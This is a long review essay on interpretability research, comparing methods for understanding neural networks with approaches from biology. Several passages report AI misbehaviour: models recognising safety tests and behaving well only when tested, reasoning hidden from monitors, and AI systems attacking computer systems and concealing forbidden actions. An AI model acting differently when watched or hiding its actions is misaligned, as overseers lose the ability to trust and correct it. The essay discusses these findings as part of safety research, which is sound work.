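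In November, his colleagues published more systematic evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture of experts, so its neurons are divided into groups and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen groups to zero for every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. In most of the neurons they studied, one job accounted for all or nearly all of the effect, though they accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

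AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description as vague as "legal language" would separate most contracts from random passages even if the neuron responded only to one kind of clause. A harder test replaced the neuron's activity with values simulated from its description. In the range where the neuron was most active, the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

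Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme followed on 23 November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated jobs, but its output is the same in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. That figure would not include a neuron that added unrelated concepts at different times.

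They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. This looks more like the many small genetic contributions to human height than like a pathway with one essential step. Unlike with height, though, researchers can often name what each neuron does.

In practical tests, neurons had much the same weakness as dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Neurons, which need no dictionary, also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

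### Objections to the clean picture

A neuron's jobs are hard to count. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system in which several AI agents work together, groups the inputs that activate a neuron into clusters by meaning. At one setting, it found about five clusters per neuron in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but some are similar enough that Cammarata might count them as one job. Words with more than one meaning also complicate the count. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will be active in passages about lenders and about rivers, and Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, warn that measures of superposition can count such double meanings as unrelated jobs.

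*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published anonymously under the name inneratom-ai (2026), questioned how far Goodfire's sparsity result extends. It measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to stay within the same limit, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in every family of ordinary models, which have no router.

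| Model family | Size (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's model also has one group of neurons that is active for every token, which the 92.2 per cent figure excludes. The calculation by inneratom-ai is that, with this group included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8. This is consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main job, because a neuron with a single job can still be one of 286,000 that the model needs. However, so many neurons could make a full account of one predicted word far too long for anyone to read, although an account of one aspect of the answer might need many fewer.

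Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons themselves, where interference would cause too much noise. Superposition is more necessary in the list because, in GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons write to only 768 numbers for each token. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and Turner and colleagues could also be right that connections between parts interfere.

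There is also evidence that networks don't mix concepts arbitrarily. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, found that the odd combinations in one language model tend to reappear in others with different designs and training. Arbitrary combinations should differ from model to model. Recursive generalization could explain the overlap if different models learn from similar text, but the paper describes the shared associations as not yet fully intelligible, which is less reassuring than calling them "clean".

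### Poor tools or the wrong parts?

Yeast biologists could blame much of the disagreement between their first protein maps on their tools. They did not doubt that the parts were proteins, which exist whether or not a test detects them. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether the parts of a neural network are neurons, poles, directions or groups of these. They can already read every weight exactly, so more precise measurement cannot settle the question.

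Poor tools seem to explain some of the early pessimism. In 2023 an automated labelling project at OpenAI, which Cammarata started, could by its most generous measure interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons. The rise to 90 per cent is too large to ignore, but the two studies used different models, labelling systems and standards of success, and the later one counted poles rather than neurons. The retrained image classifier allows a fairer comparison. There the architecture made much of the difference, so early researchers were also working with models that were harder to interpret.

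The dictionaries failed in a more particular way: they did not stay much the same when someone compiled them again, as a parts list should. Their features were not simply an illusion, since people could recognise many of them and intervening on these changed the model's answers. Neurons are trivially stable, because everyone who opens the same model finds the same ones. That makes them a better shared reference, much like a gene's position on a chromosome, without proving that they are the best units for explaining behaviour.

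Biologists also learned, from the yeast deletions and other work, that a complete list of a system's parts doesn't always explain its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team has recently moved away from trying to decompose whole models (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

The claim that neurons are clean is at least easy to check, and inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of the 90 per cent figure. The study would be most informative if it mixed in neurons from a network with random weights, without telling the labellers which were which.

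## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over which level to study

If researchers cannot agree on what a network's parts are, they might do better to start from something else. In May 2025 they began arguing in public about what the starting point should be, and by December 2026 two of the best-known interpretability teams had changed their plans.

### The case for starting at the top

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the most sweeping objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe a language model as a complex system, in which a huge number of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts up; meteorologists, for example, do not track every molecule in the air. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could spell out a model's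 reasoning step by step, since people often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next. They think it is an assumption that such steps exist.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, and judge that over a decade of work has produced returns close to zero. Some saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tested it on a different collection of text. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

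These failures are real, but saliency maps were never meant to find mechanisms, so their failures are little evidence about whether mechanisms can be found. The essay also lists the disappointments of one approach but only the successes of the other, which makes the two hard to compare.

### Finding and using a direction

The approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer is representation engineering, which Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others introduced in 2023. It studies patterns of activity across many neurons, treating each pattern as a direction. To find a direction for honesty, say, a researcher gives the model honest and dishonest prompts, records the activations h at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

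v = average h on honest prompts − average h on dishonest prompts

(The 2023 paper applied a more elaborate statistical method to the same kind of contrast.)

Suppose the layer has only two numbers, which average (4, 6) on honest prompts and (1, 2) on dishonest ones. Then v is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the same direction with length 1 is v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what the researcher can do with a new activation, h = (5, 5).

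| Use | Calculation | Activation afterwards | Reading along v̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the property | h · v̂ | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Steer away from it | h − v | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Remove it | h − (h · v̂)v̂ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Readings average 7.2 for the honest prompts and 2.2 for the dishonest ones, so the new activation looks honest, and steering makes it look dishonest. The last row is a form of ablation that affects many neurons slightly instead of silencing one.

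The vector v contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. If the honest prompts were also more polite, steering with v would change politeness too, so the researcher has to match the prompts in other respects.

According to AI Frontiers, researchers have used representation engineering to make models forget dangerous knowledge, answer more honestly and resist attacks. These results show that the behaviour depends on something along the direction researchers alter in the model's activations, but not how later layers turn it into an honest answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott think engineers often don't need to know how.

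### Can a short explanation capture a huge model?

Their most general argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind is too short to capture what a leading model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation fills about a kilobyte, or one paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job.

The arithmetic supports them if the goal is a complete explanation. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes. Engineers can often store weights in a quarter of the usual space with little loss, but that only reduces the ratio to 250 million.

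Most explanations, however, answer a single question. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, or just over a megabyte, while the equation for integral feedback fits on one line. Nobody could rebuild the bacterium from that equation, but it explains why tumbling returns to its baseline, and it holds when experimenters change the amounts of the proteins. An explanation can also be larger than one person can remember. Biologists use computers to work out the consequences of metabolic models with more than 1,500 genes.

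The argument also counts against representation engineering. In a layer of 8,000 numbers, a direction takes up about 16 kilobytes and describes only what many prompts have in common.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more persuasive when they argue that much of a model's complexity comes from handling cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those cases. A simple explanation could therefore leave out the cases a safety engineer needs to know about.

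Yet looking inside a model can also uncover an exception. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict in new images. This one favourable case doesn't show how many other exceptions the researchers missed.

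### Google DeepMind turns to practical problems

Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also reached a pessimistic conclusion, but for different reasons. In Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they would stop aiming for complete reverse engineering and work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They would check their progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet.

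The team had several reasons. Dictionaries of features still reproduced activations with large errors, and self-repair made ablations hard to interpret. Newer models also worked through long chains of text and used outside tools, so explaining one predicted word covered less and less of what they did. The models had also begun to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone was testing them.

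The team also regretted spending 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. It later could not say how useful a somewhat smaller error was. It learned more from trying to use the features in practice, even though the results were mostly poor.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for recognising tests, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

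This is good evidence that a crude tool can be useful, but it is less clear why the rate rose. Subtracting a large vector can disturb a model in other ways, which Google DeepMind names as a core difficulty of such experiments. One check is to subtract random vectors of the same length. If the rate rose as much, the model's awareness of being tested would not be the explanation.

### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

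In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh objects that the new strategy mixes two standards: whether researchers learned something about the model, and whether a metric improved. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than methods that ignore them, but has to compete with those methods. If the metric alone decides which projects continue, researchers will keep the ones that beat the easier methods, whether or not they learned anything from them.

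Yogesh's example is a system that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers concede that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the description could include things the activation does not contain. Such a system might help with a safety task and still describe the model incorrectly.

A proxy can also diverge from the goal it stands for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceived people more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the new strategy but describes this as a risk throughout it.

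In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that researchers who must foresee a benefit within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right about different discoveries, so the exchange gives little guidance on how many people should do each kind of work.

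The team's best answer is that a proxy task can test understanding itself. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. Researchers can also look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving, or predict that removing a certain direction will make it stop refusing harmful requests.

These examples answer much of Yogesh's criticism, but he and Nanda's team would still disagree if researchers found the hidden goal just by questioning the model cleverly. Nanda's team would count that as a success, and recommends trying such simple methods first. Yogesh would consider the model as mysterious as before. Nanda's team does not want ambitious reverse engineering to stop, but would judge it by the same practical results.

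### Anthropic and the Jacobian lens

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only its written reasoning could miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted.

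Anthropic's team still does more basic science than the DeepMind announcement might suggest. Part of its new work describes what Lindsey calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens turns an activation in the middle of a model into a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

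Suppose a researcher slightly changes h, the running list of numbers at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final list at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each final number for a small change in each number of h. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

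They then apply it to an activation:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, W_U is the matrix that gives every token its score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result replaces all the later layers with one matrix, so it only approximates what they do.

The averaging separates what an activation represents from how the model happens to be using it. In the invented example below, a direction is active whenever the text is in Spanish. The numbers show how much the score of each of three words would rise if that direction were strengthened.

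| Context | "Spanish" | "hola" | "dos" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks which language this is | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A greeting comes next | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A list of numbers continues | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Average** | **1.7** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

In two of the three contexts another word gains most, but the average puts "Spanish" first.

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its answer contained only the count, but the top words in the lens included "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, the words showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or recognised a suspicious search result as an attempt to manipulate it. In safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared, and ablating those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

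The researchers also suppressed the whole set of representations that the lens picks out. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a narrower case, in which an intervention left the model's automatic processing of Spanish intact but disrupted its ability to name the language or reason about it.

The researchers concluded that language models have a small set of representations that many of their processes can use. They compared this set to the global workspace in neuroscience, a proposed mechanism by which the brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought. They took no position on whether models have experiences.

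Their most persuasive test was based on the prediction that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever it was stopped and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in ordinary conversations too, and ablating the new representations largely reversed the improvement. In the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), Nanda replicates some of the paper's findings on an open model.

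The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. There are more word directions than dimensions, so researchers can split the same activation into words in many ways and must choose how many words to allow. In October, Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in Anthropic's updates that some token positions had been adding noise to the average. They sorted the activations into groups, fitted a Jacobian to each group and gave almost no weight to the groups that produced poor results. The new version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

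### General laws and rare exceptions

In *Interpretability through two lenses* (August 2025), Raphaël Sarfati had proposed looking for something more general. He thought that features and circuits had made models harder to grasp, because researchers had to interpret millions of features and an astronomical number of possible circuits. Physicists can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following its molecules, and Sarfati hoped for similar quantities in language models. As early signs, he cited findings that different networks follow similar paths during training and that a linear map can align one network's representations with another's.

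These regularities suggest that networks have something in common, but nobody has yet used them to predict a particular model's behaviour as physicists predict the pressure of a gas. Pressure is a good summary partly because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, whereas neurons in a trained network have different connections and do different jobs.

A reader of the essay replied that dangerous behaviour may lie in the details that an average removes. If one rhyming sentence can get past a model's safety training, there will be no warning of it in a quantity averaged over millions of parameters. The reader added that a quantity is valuable for safety only if engineers can steer it easily and predictably. Sarfati answered that he did not want to discard the details, but thought a general law might guide researchers, much as knowing that perpetual motion is impossible guides physicists.

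The same objection partly applies to the Jacobian lens. Suppose a representation raises a word's score by 10 in one prompt out of 1,000 and has no effect in the others. Its average effect is 0.01, far below that of a representation that adds 1 every time. An auditor relying on the lens might overlook the first representation, although it could determine the model's behaviour in the one case that matters.

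### Are mechanism and behaviour rivals?

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers need not choose one level. In biology, a mechanism usually contains smaller mechanisms. A neuron's firing helps explain how an animal moves, and the opening of channels in the neuron's membrane explains the firing. The two explanations are equally mechanistic. On this view, a study of directions and a study of circuits may describe the same computation at different scales, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism is misplaced.

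Besides explaining behaviour, researchers can use it to learn about a mechanism by studying where a model breaks down. Wang and colleagues tested a claim about attention heads in GPT-2 small purely through the model's behaviour. When they added a second mention of "Mary", the model chose the wrong name much more often, as they had predicted from their circuit.

Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people explain, predict and change the network's behavior. If a larger dictionary splits one feature into several finer ones, neither version has to be wrong. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about detail, but it does not justify dictionaries that change with the random starting values, because those differences serve none of these purposes.

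Kästner and Crook turn a similar view into a research plan. They want interpretability researchers to coordinate strategies from the life sciences: divide a behaviour into smaller functions, find the parts that carry them out, test those parts by experiment, and combine the findings into one explanation. They aim to understand the system as a whole, and they see taking it apart as compatible with that aim. They accept that this will take more time and labour than methods built to explain single decisions.

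In its May 2026 updates, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with that feature will change the model's behaviour. Someone who wants only a useful steering direction may therefore still benefit from studying those connections.

This view cannot settle how a laboratory should divide its staff, which is a large part of the dispute. Hendrycks and Hiscott want mechanistic research to receive less money and attention, but they do not want all of it to end. Even if the levels are compatible, it does not follow that each deserves equal funding.

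### Evidence from biology or only an analogy?

Hendrycks and Hiscott use biology only as an illustration. They say that nobody could understand living things by starting from subatomic particles, which is true, but molecular biologists start from genes and proteins. The history of biology supports Hendrycks and Hiscott less than their illustration does. Beadle and Tatum made progress by starting from chemical reactions instead of visible traits. But geneticists later predicted height without knowing the pathways, so starting from the trait can also work when the goal is prediction.

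The essay's strongest evidence from neural networks is that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer from this that individual components reveal little. Most yeast genes can also be deleted individually without killing the cell, yet the old maps of yeast metabolism were largely correct.

Google DeepMind's argument does not depend on biology, but biologists' experience gives it some support, since phenotypic screens found useful drugs before anyone knew their targets. That experience also supports the critics, because teams in the first Virtual Cell Challenge could raise one of their scores by exaggerating every predicted change. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* warns about this kind of drift from the real goal.

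Anthropic's researchers borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. They used it to come up with experiments, but their results do not depend on the comparison with the brain. They acknowledge that a language model has no obvious counterpart to the brain's separate processors, or to the loops through which those processors exchange information.

Sarfati relies mostly on physics, but he also cites biological evidence. In 2008 Greg Stephens, William Bialek and colleagues found that combinations of four basic shapes account for about 95 per cent of the variation in the posture of a crawling *C. elegans*, and they wrote equations for how the posture changes. They did this without tracing the worm's 302 neurons. Their equations describe normal crawling, though, and a biologist could not use them to work out which neuron to repair in a worm that cannot crawl.

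Genetics also supports the reply to Sarfati. By the formula geneticists use for height, a variant that is found on one chromosome in 10,000 and makes a person 65 mm shorter would add about 0.85 mm² to the variance in the population. A variant found on half of all chromosomes would add slightly more, about 1 mm², even if its effect were only 1.43 mm. A list ranked by variance would place the rare variant below the common one, although the rare variant's effect on a carrier is about 45 times as large.

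The philosophers draw on how biologists work. In chemotaxis, for example, researchers needed the behaviour to know what to explain and the mechanism to know which proteins to change. Kästner and Crook also claim that complex AI systems are best studied in the same way as organisms, but that claim needs evidence from AI systems, such as the case of CLIP.

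## How cells and trained networks differ, and which methods this affects

Whether a method from biology will help researchers interpret neural networks depends on why it worked or failed in biology. Some methods failed because biologists could not measure what they needed, which is seldom a problem in neural networks. Others worked because evolution had given cells separable parts and feedback loops, and training may not give a network either.

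### What complete access removes

A researcher who has a model's weights can read every one exactly, record every activation, and repeat a run with a single number changed. Several obstacles that held biologists up disappear. The wiring diagram has no false or missing links, and a copied model has no stray mutations of the kind that spoiled some yeast deletion strains. An ablation never kills the network, so a researcher can still inspect its output after removing an essential part. (Outsiders cannot do any of this with most leading commercial models, because the developers keep the weights private.)

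Jonas and Kording had the same access to their processor but still could not determine how it works. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a living example. Biologists mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour. This is weaker evidence than the processor study, because the worm's map does not show how strongly each connection acts.

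A simulated nervous system has no such gaps. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, studied a simulation based on the fly's wiring, in which other researchers had found a 148-neuron circuit sufficient for walking. No version with one or two neurons fewer worked, so it looked like the only possible answer. But when Mahdavi and colleagues let the walking score fall by 0.10 instead of 0.05, other circuits of about the same size passed. When they changed only the task, the best circuits they found for the two tasks shared 3 of 11 searchable neurons (the inputs and outputs were fixed in advance). A researcher therefore has to say what a circuit is for, and how well it must work, before asking which parts it needs.

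Even with complete access to a network, testing every connection can take too much computation. Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with only 2.9 million parameters. When they rewrote it as direct connections between interpretable units, such as tokens and features, it had about 331 million connections. To test whether a connection helps or harms the model's predictions, they removed it and averaged the effect over about a billion tokens. This took so much computation that they could test only samples of a few thousand connections.

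### Where biological modules come from

Geneticists can study one pathway at a time partly because cells are modular, with groups of molecules that interact mainly with one another. Evolution on a computer usually produces a tangle instead. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon looked for the missing ingredient by evolving small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to answer yes if

(X differs from Y) *and* (Z differs from W)

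The other goal replaced "and" with "or". Circuits that evolved towards one fixed goal were tangled. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits developed separate parts for the two comparisons and another to combine the results. Such a circuit can adapt to each switch by changing only the combining part. *Evolution of Modularity*, an essay by John Wentworth on this chapter of Alon's textbook, adds that the circuits reached a given performance much faster with changing goals, although they had to keep readjusting.

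An invented example with two weights shows how changing goals can favour separation. Suppose the output a·x₁ + b·x₂ should equal x₁. In an environment where both inputs are always 1, any weights that add up to 1 work, such as 0.3 and 0.7. In another environment, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, so a − b must equal 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 works in both environments, and this solution ignores the irrelevant input, x₂. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) worked out the mathematics of a simple model of evolution under changing goals in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*.

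Wentworth's counterexample is the ribosome. Its task hardly ever changes, and most of its pieces have no obvious separate function. Hartwell and his colleagues called the ribosome a module of the cell, and it can still be one without having modules inside it.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, proposed a different cause. Connections are costly to build and maintain, and a network with few or short connections tends to fall into clusters. They evolved networks that looked at eight pixels and reported whether there was an object on both the left and the right. In half of the experiments, selection also favoured networks with less wiring. They measured modularity as

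Q = share of links inside modules − share expected by chance

With two equal modules, half the links would fall within a module by chance, so a network with 10 of its 12 links within modules would score 0.83 − 0.5 = 0.33.

| After 25,000 generations | Selected for performance | Selected for performance and low wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
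| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when "both" became "either" | 65 | 3 |

(The last row comes from a further set of runs, which began with networks that already gave perfect answers.)

Biologists have several plausible explanations for modules but have not agreed on one. Wiring clearly uses resources in a brain, but whether it does in gene networks is more speculative, as Clune and colleagues acknowledge. Changing goals do not always produce modules. In the simulated gene networks of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), alternating targets did not produce them under any combination of settings. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) treats sparse wiring as strengthening the effect of other causes.

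### Does ordinary training apply the same pressures?

For most of its training, a language model has the same goal, predicting the next token. Developers shuffle the text, so the mix stays much the same throughout. They change the goal only a few times, when they later train the model to follow instructions, whereas Kashtan and Alon switched goals every 20 generations. Varied text might have a similar effect without switching, since the two-weight example also has only one solution when both environments are mixed together. Clune's networks are evidence against relying on this, because those selected only for performance stayed tangled even though every test included all 256 possible patterns.

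Developers often use weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squares of the weights. Unlike a connection cost, this penalty can favour more connections. For example, if a neuron can receive the same signal through one connection of strength 1 or two of strength ½, the squares sum to 1 for the single connection and ½ for the pair, so weight decay favours the pair.

| Penalty on | One connection | Two half-strength connections |
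|---|---|---|
| squares of the weights (weight decay) | 1 | 0.5 |
| sizes of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| number of connections | 1 | 2 |

The way gradient descent changes weights may matter too. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modules evolved on modular goals when mutations multiplied connection strengths, but not when they added to them. Multiplying a weak connection leaves it weak, so connections near zero tend to stay there. Gradient descent adds to each weight, although its steps are chosen to reduce the error, while mutations are random.

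In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues found that networks usually divide into clusters more cleanly after ordinary training than they do with random initial weights. An exploratory post, *regularization causes modularity causes generalization*, attributes this to regularisation, the family of training techniques that includes weight decay and dropout. The tendency towards clusters is modest and statistical, and falls far short of producing modules that a researcher could study separately.

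### Forcing networks to be sparse

Researchers can also apply the pressure deliberately. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

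They gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model held at its average activity. At the same accuracy on the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects an opening mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

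Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so the result is roughly the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. Two opening brackets in 8 tokens give 0.25, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than a single bracket gives in a short list. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than the size of the circuits, because the researchers predicted the failure from their explanation and had not used it to find that explanation.

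At a fixed total size, a sparser model predicts code less well. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts better and is easier to interpret, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that anyone will build leading models this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both the computing requirement and the limit on size as problems.

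The small circuits can also be misleading. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size, then ran the same search on a nonsense task. The model had to produce "when" after sentences about a girl and "is" after sentences about a boy. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate, although the model had never learned this rule. A real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

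In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which one person was male and the other female. Many of the circuits chose the pronoun by taking the opposite of the second person's gender, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The original model got 81 per cent of those sentences right, so it must have been using a different method. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. But Gao and colleagues used the same search method to measure their 16-fold reduction, so that measurement needs repeating with a search that checks whether the circuit works the same way as the model.

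In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed sampled nonzero weights one at a time and had a language model write a short rule for where each removal changed the predictions. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this repaired most of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else repaired little. On new text, rules passed reliably for 15 and 10 per cent of the weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. Sparse training made a large difference, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no simple rule.

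Other kinds of sparsity seem to cost less. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, took models with up to 7 billion parameters that had already been through training and cut their attention connections to about 0.4 per cent without making their predictions worse. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a trained weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

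W ≈ A · B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a small unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can ablate each unit separately. Yan and colleagues tried this on one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model, but replaced all of the attention and neuron matrices only in GPT-2 small.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active, rather than the connections between them. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, lets only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer respond to each token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted which passages would activate it 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. When the researchers trained a smaller ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, each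 neuron in the smaller layer mixed about 150 neurons from the sparse layer. Compression can therefore cause superposition, though this experiment does not show whether ordinary training does too.

### Do working systems have to be understandable?

Wentworth believes people can often understand evolved systems even if nobody has forced them to be simple. He once agreed with an engineer who refused to analyse an evolved electronic circuit because it was not designed for people to understand. Alon's textbook, which lists a few designs that do certain jobs reliably, helped change his mind.

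One of Alon's examples is a receptor that both activates and deactivates the same signalling molecule. This looks wasteful. If there are R receptors and T signalling molecules, of which x are active, then

dx/dt = k₁R(T − x) − k₂Rx

The number of active molecules settles at x = T · k₁/(k₁ + k₂). This number does not depend on R, so a cell with 20 per cent more receptors than usual sends the same signal.

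A reader objected that textbooks naturally contain the mechanisms biologists already understand. Another pointed out that the same selection occurs within each example, because maps of bacterial gene networks leave out connections that are hard to detect. Wentworth replied that failing to understand a system does not prove it is opaque, and that he had wrongly called several systems opaque himself. He accepts that opaque programs exist, as cryptography suggests.

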